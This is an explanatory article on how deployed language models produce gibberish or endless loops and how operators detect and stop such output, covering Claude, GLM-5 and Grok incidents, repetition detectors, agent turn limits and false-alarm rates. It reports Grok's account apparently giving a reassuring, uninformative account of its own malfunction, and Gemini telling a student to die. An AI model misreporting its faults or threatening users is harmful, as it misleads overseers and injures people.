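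The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until April 10. It did not cause a verbatim loop, and Anthropic says the system that runs its models was working normally. The fault passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to reproduce. About six months after Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, its evaluations again failed to reproduce a fault at first, and users' examples helped identify it. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories to review, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

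Chinese developer Zhipu AI had a problem that looks closer to the 2025 faults in Claude. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled output, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. The article, which summarizes a technical post by the company, links these problems to heavy load on a service that handles hundreds of millions of calls for such tasks a day. Anthropic, by contrast, stated that demand and server load had not caused Claude's faults. The article is weaker evidence than the reports by OpenAI and Anthropic because it is secondhand.

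Some odd wording does come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins to reward signals in its training. A habit learned in training should appear on every correctly working server, whereas a faulty kernel affects only the machines that use it. Running the same model on different hardware can therefore help tell the two apart.

### Grok Lite in August 2026

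The most recent prominent case has no published diagnosis. On August 19, 2026, users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began to report strings of unrelated words. One user asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs with phrases such as "two for planets can practical and often cheese", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). TechCrunch reported the problem on August 20 but could not reproduce it. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* adds that source links in some answers led to websites about reinforcement learning research instead of relevant pages.

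TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* reports that Grok's answers typically began sensibly and then turned into nonsense, and that the problem seemed to affect the website but not the mobile apps. The American Bazaar found no similar reports from people using Grok within the social network X. Reports had stopped by that Friday.

An official-looking explanation that appeared on August 20 called the text "pure word salad" and "a rare temporary generation glitch", and advised users to start a new chat or generate the answer again. The American Bazaar presents this as a company statement. Gizmodo describes it as a reply from Grok's account on X and treats it as the chatbot explaining its own malfunction, which would make it worthless as a diagnosis. Even if an employee wrote it, "generation glitch" only describes the symptom. The advice apparently helped most users, though some said the gibberish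 continued after they refreshed the page.

A fault in the serving system is a plausible explanation. The problem was largely confined to one version of the product, disappeared within days and did not occur in TechCrunch's tests, which would all fit a bad configuration on some servers. But an excessively high temperature could produce similar text, because an answer may begin well and become less coherent as unlikely words accumulate in the context. A calculation error that occurs only once an answer reaches a certain length would look much the same. xAI gave no technical details that would help to choose between these explanations.

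The detailed reports on Claude and Codex contradict TecnoAndroid's suggestion that AI companies generally publish no post-mortems of such incidents. Even OpenAI's brief note on ChatGPT identified the component that had failed. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, records that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and that the problem is resolved. The entry's text is AI-generated and gives no cause, so it does not show who wrote the explanation on X.

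### What a status page measures

The reply from Grok's account also stated that xAI's status page showed every Grok service as fully operational, with no incidents. This can be true while users are receiving gibberish, because companies often judge a service by its availability:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{requests answered without a technical error}}{\text{all requests}}$$

If a service answers a million requests and 10,000 of the answers are incoherent, its availability is still 100%. The server accepts each request, generates tokens at the normal speed and returns them without an error. An automatic check would have to examine the text itself to detect the fault.

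An ordinary outage, by contrast, is easy to record. On September 3, 2026, Grok stopped working for three and a half hours after a failure at a computing center in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the status page called it a "models outage" and that the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, apologized publicly.

Status pages can include bad output if someone decides to report it. OpenAI says the metrics on its status page measure availability, but it opened an incident there when ChatGPT produced nonsense in 2024 and updated it through the night. The entry began with user reports, so even a company willing to publish such faults may learn of them only after users have received bad answers.

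## How deployed systems detect and stop broken output

A system can produce gibberish and still count as available, so operators need other checks. They can limit the resources a request can use before the model starts, look for loops while it generates output, and test finished answers. Most automatic checks look for repetition, because a program can recognize it without understanding the text.

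### Limits before the model starts

Operators can rarely tell from a request that it will cause a breakdown. A filter can reject a prompt that contains the same word 1,000 times, but a request to list the 88 constellations looks harmless. Operators therefore also cap the length of the answer. If a typical answer takes 500 tokens and the limit is 8,000, a loop can use at most 16 times as many tokens as a typical answer. A lower limit would save more tokens but cut off more of the long answers that users want.

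A cap on the length of each answer does little to stop an agent from repeating itself. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, such as a command that reads a file or runs a test. The model writes another answer after it receives the result of each call, so the agent can repeat itself indefinitely in short, well-formed answers. Hou (2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop in *When Agents Do Not Stop*.

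Such loops can be expensive. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the model sometimes kept calling the same tool for hours, in some cases 37, although every call succeeded. The user's app had made 83 requests in one day, which cost more than £400. When the user ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. These are one person's figures, but a simple time limit would have prevented most of the cost.

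Some agents limit the number of steps they take. The coding agent code in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs* sets a limit of 200 rounds for the main agent and 20 for each helper agent it starts. When the main agent reaches its limit, the user can stop it or allow 50 or 200 more rounds. Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line program for Gemini, has no default limit on turns, according to its settings page. It tries to detect loops instead.

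### Finding a repeating tail

The simplest detector checks whether the text ends in several copies of the same passage. For each possible passage length $P$, it counts how many tokens in a row have matched the token $P$ places earlier. When the model adds token $x_t$, the program updates every count:

$$m_P(t) = \begin{cases} m_P(t-1) + 1 & \text{if } x_t = x_{t-P} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

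It reports a loop of $k$ copies as soon as, for any $P$,

$$m_P(t) \ge (k-1)P$$

The factor is $k-1$ because the first copy has nothing earlier to match. Suppose that $k$ is 3, that each word is one token, and that the model writes "She said no and then no and then no and then":

| Position | Word | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | She said no and then | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
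| 7 | and | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | then | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | no | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | and | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | then | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Three copies of a three-token passage require a count of six, so the alarm goes off at the eleventh token.

This method misses soft loops because a single different token resets the count. In "48. Volans 49. Volans 50. Volans", the changing number resets $m_3$ every three tokens, so the count never rises above two. Catching such lists requires a separate rule, like the one Lazaridis and colleagues used.

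The range of passage lengths also affects which repetitions the detector catches. With a minimum of one token, it would flag "very very very". Lazaridis and colleagues' range of 5 to 40 tokens avoids this but misses longer passages. Chen and Wang used a detector that searches for passages of up to 400 tokens. This takes at most 400 comparisons per token, which is negligible compared with the model's calculations. However, with $k$ at 3, a 400-token loop runs for 1,200 tokens before the detector can report it.

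### How Gemini CLI detects loops

Google's open-source Gemini CLI (Google, 2025) looks for repeated text, repeated tool calls and conversations that make no progress. It checks text as it arrives, sliding a fixed-size window along it and converting each chunk into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same characters. When a hash recurs, the program compares the chunks themselves, since different chunks can occasionally share a hash.

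The program reports a loop when the same chunk has occurred a set number of times close together. If a chunk is $c$ characters long and its latest $k$ occurrences start at positions $i_1$ to $i_k$, the condition is

$$\frac{i_k - i_1}{k-1} \le 5c$$

Suppose the chunk is 50 characters long and the threshold is ten occurrences. A sentence that takes up 30 characters, including the space after it, recurs every 30 characters, well within the limit of 250. The tenth occurrence of the first chunk ends after 320 characters, so the detector triggers during the eleventh copy of the sentence. A 300-character paragraph that repeats forever would never trigger it, because its copies are too far apart. Without the distance limit, a long answer that used the same standard phrase in ten different places would count as a loop.

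Gemini CLI turns off its repetition check inside code blocks, since normal code is repetitive. This leaves a serious gap, because the models Chen and Wang tested looped far more often in structured text than in prose, and a model that gets stuck while writing a long data file may do so inside a code block.

Gemini CLI compares each tool call with the one before it and counts identical calls in a row. The threshold is five, according to the developer of koda_core, who modeled its detector on Gemini CLI's.

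Neither rule catches an agent that keeps trying slightly different versions of the same failed repair. To catch this, Gemini CLI periodically uses a language model to check whether the conversation is stuck, and it adjusts how often it checks. By default, Gemini 3 Flash does this check and the larger Gemini 3 Pro does a second one. A model can recognize repetition in meaning, which a comparison of characters cannot, but each check requires another request and the model can be wrong. Vybestack (2025) uses nearly the same code for repeated text and tool calls but limits the number of turns instead of using a model check. This limit needs no extra requests and is more predictable, but it also stops long tasks that are going well.

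Google turns on loop detection in Gemini CLI by default, and users can turn it off. According to the settings page, Antigravity CLI will replace Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users on June 18.

### Counting tool calls

Other agents count repeated calls differently, and small differences in the rule change which loops they catch. The coding agent Crush checks the last ten steps and reports a loop if the same call appears more than five times (*loop_detection.go*). In the table, A and B stand for two different calls, with one call per step.

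| Last ten calls | Five identical calls in a row | More than five identical calls in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A A A A A | Detected | Detected |
| A A B A A B A A B A | Missed | Detected |
| A B A B A B A B A B | Missed | Missed |

Crush's rule catches more patterns, but both rules miss an agent that alternates between two calls, making each exactly five times in ten steps. An agent might do this when it keeps applying and undoing the same change.

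koda_core accepts such gaps on purpose. Its developer wrote a test to confirm that 20 rounds of reading a file, editing it and running the same test do not trigger the alarm, because programmers work this way. An agent that goes through the same three steps without making progress therefore continues until it reaches the limit of 200 rounds. The detector can also give false alarms, since it compares only the tool's name and the first 200 characters of its instructions. Five attempts to write a long file would look identical if they differed only after that point.

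OpenClaw, another agent, counts repeated calls among the last 30. It warns after 10 repeats and blocks further calls after 20, but users have to turn this guard on. A separate guard runs by default after compaction, which shortens the conversation to free up space. This is a sensible time to check because an agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may well repeat it. Claude Code became repetitive in 2026 when a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

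koda_core's developer claims that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. If so, that is reasonable only if the models rarely loop.

### Loss of variety and rising confidence

A detector can also measure how varied the text is, without looking for a particular passage. *Circular Reasoning* found that entropy fell almost to zero when a loop began and that a classifier reading the model's internal numbers could often give a warning earlier. *LoopGuard*, from April 2026, combines several simpler signals. It examines the latest 256 tokens and issues a warning when at least two of these conditions hold:

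| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Different tokens as a share of all tokens | Below 20% |
| Compressed size as a share of original size | Below 12% |
| Probability of the most likely token | Above 90% for about six tokens in a row |

The first condition means that 256 tokens include at most 51 distinct tokens. The second is much stricter than Whisper's compression check, which triggers another decoding attempt when the transcript compresses to less than about 42% of its original size.

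The program responds to a warning only if the output also has a repeating tail or goes several steps with almost nothing new. It does not act during the first 64 tokens or for 32 tokens after each response.

When the program acts, it edits the key-value cache, the model's stored record of earlier text. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually contain part of the instructions, and an evenly spaced sample of the distant text. From the recent text, it removes the repeated blocks and keeps a sample of the rest. The model then continues with most of the repetition gone from the cache, which weakens the self-reinforcement. If the loop soon returns, the program keeps even less of the recent text.

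The researchers tested this on their loop-inducing requests for data extraction and repeated revision. Their test, LoopBench, is unrelated to the test of the same name by Duan and colleagues.

| Task and model | Loops, normal cache | Loops, edited cache | Average tokens, normal | Average tokens, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Extraction, Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
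| Revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Revision, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

The results depended heavily on when the program edited the cache. When it didn't wait for signs of a loop, it intervened 12.5 times per answer, and 79.8% of answers still looped. When it relied on the model's confidence alone, 35.4% looped, and 21.2% of its interventions came too early. A model is often confident for good reasons, for example when it is writing a closing bracket. With all the signals, the program intervened 4.8 times per answer, evidently because the loops kept coming back.

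These results probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers counted an answer as a loop only if it had few distinct tokens, compressed well and ran almost to the 2,500-token limit. The program detects the first two signs and acts to remove them, so the test partly measures whether the program meets its own thresholds. An answer could pass the test and still be useless, and the main results do not show whether the extracted data were correct.

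The one check on quality used questions that require facts from several documents. Qwen and Llama models of similar size scored 53.6 with the edited cache and 50.5 with the full one, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the correct answers, so the editing did no harm on this test. But all the models were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their detector may miss text that repeats the same idea in new words.

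### Why most alarms can be false

Legitimate repetition causes false alarms. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer contains 98 zeros in a row. Cursor's detector flagged them as a loop, cut the answer off and displayed an error message. This happened with models from three developers. A Cursor staff member agreed that this was a mistake and suggested putting the digits in a code block or splitting them into groups of eight. The user confirmed that a code block worked, which suggests that Cursor, like Gemini CLI, checks code less strictly.

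Even a detector that rarely makes such mistakes can produce mostly false alarms, because loops are so uncommon. Suppose a service gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are loops. Its detector catches 82% of the loops, about the share that Lazaridis and colleagues' detector found, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other answers. It therefore raises 820 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and only 14% of its alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that loop, $r$ the share of loops the detector catches and $f$ the share of normal answers it flags, then

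$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With so few loops, nearly everything depends on $f$:

| Normal answers wrongly flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 14% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 62% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | 94% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, catching every loop would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%.

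A second check is more effective. Suppose a language model reviews all 5,815 flagged answers, confirms 95% of the real loops and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 779 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so 61% are correct. The operator pays for fewer than 6,000 extra reviews per million answers, so it can afford to use a large model for them. This is a good argument for a two-stage design like Gemini CLI's, as long as the two checks do not make the same mistakes, such as taking 98 zeros for a loop.

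### What to do after an alarm

Stopping generation costs the operator the least because it saves the remaining tokens, but the user gets an incomplete answer or none at all. Cursor shows an error message with instructions to try a different model or start a new conversation. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, another Cursor user complained of losing work while still being charged for the tokens. A staff member replied that loop detection can trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes, where an interruption does the most damage.

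A program can instead discard the answer and try again. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured outputs in Chen and Wang's tests. If each attempt were independent, the chance of two loops in a row would be about 4%, and of three in a row about 1%. The real chances are higher because some prompts cause loops much more often than others. Retrying is pointless under greedy decoding, which gave identical output all three times each prompt was run in the LoopGuard tests. A retry therefore has to change something, as Whisper's program does when it raises the temperature. Retrying also makes users wait longer, and they may already have read part of the discarded answer.

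A system often doesn't need to discard the whole answer. In the earlier example, a program could delete the second and third copies of "no and then" and let the model continue from "She said no and then". This keeps the good part of the answer and removes the copies that make further repetition more likely. The model may still generate "no" again, so the program could exclude that token once or raise the temperature for the next few tokens. Repairing output this way requires more complicated software, because the program has to find where the loop began as well as detect it.

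A system can also warn the model before stopping the agent. On the first alarm, koda_core sends the model a message saying that it has called the same tool repeatedly with identical instructions. It stops the agent only if the model does this again. A false alarm therefore results in just one unnecessary message, so the detector can be more sensitive. However, a real loop wastes at least five more calls before koda_core stops the agent.

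Sometimes the user has to abandon the whole conversation. Maqwr's *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover* describes Gemini repeating phrases in the coding tool Antigravity until the user's quota ran out. A reply on Google's forum recommended starting a new conversation. This removes the repetition from the context, but the user has to explain the task again.

Finally, the operator can hand the task to a stronger model or to a person. The stronger model should not receive the repeated text, because such text made even QwQ-32B loop in Pipis and colleagues' tests. Human review takes a lot of time, mostly because of false alarms. At two minutes each, the 5,815 alarms in the example would take about 194 hours to review, with only 27 of those hours spent on real loops.

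### Checks on finished answers

Loop detectors do not notice word salad, which has plenty of variety and no repeating tail. Operators can look for it by testing a sample of finished answers. If a proportion $p$ of all answers is broken, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one broken answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one answer in 1,000 is broken, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one broken answer, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every broken answer and that the sample covers all the servers. Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, which addresses the second assumption.

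User reports cover every server, but they arrive late and often lack the details that engineers need. Google's forum staff had to ask Maqwr which model, program version and operating system were involved. Cursor's error messages include a request number that its engineers can use to look up the failed request.

Content filters check finished answers for material such as threats or sexual content. A list with 41 entries of "Volans" contains nothing they are designed to block, but they are the only automatic defense against harmful text that is fluent. In November 2024, CBS News reported that Gemini had threatened a graduate student in Michigan who was using it for homework about the problems of older adults. Gemini wrote "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed", called him a burden on society and asked him to die.

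A loop detector would not have flagged Gemini's message to the student, because no passage occurred three times in a row, although several sentences began with "You are". Gemini's safety filters are meant to block text that encourages harm, but they let the message through. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar output. The term "non-sensical" is misleading, because every sentence made sense and the student understood the message as a threat. Google gave no cause in its statement, so it is unclear whether the message had anything in common with the loops and word salad that the other checks are designed to catch.
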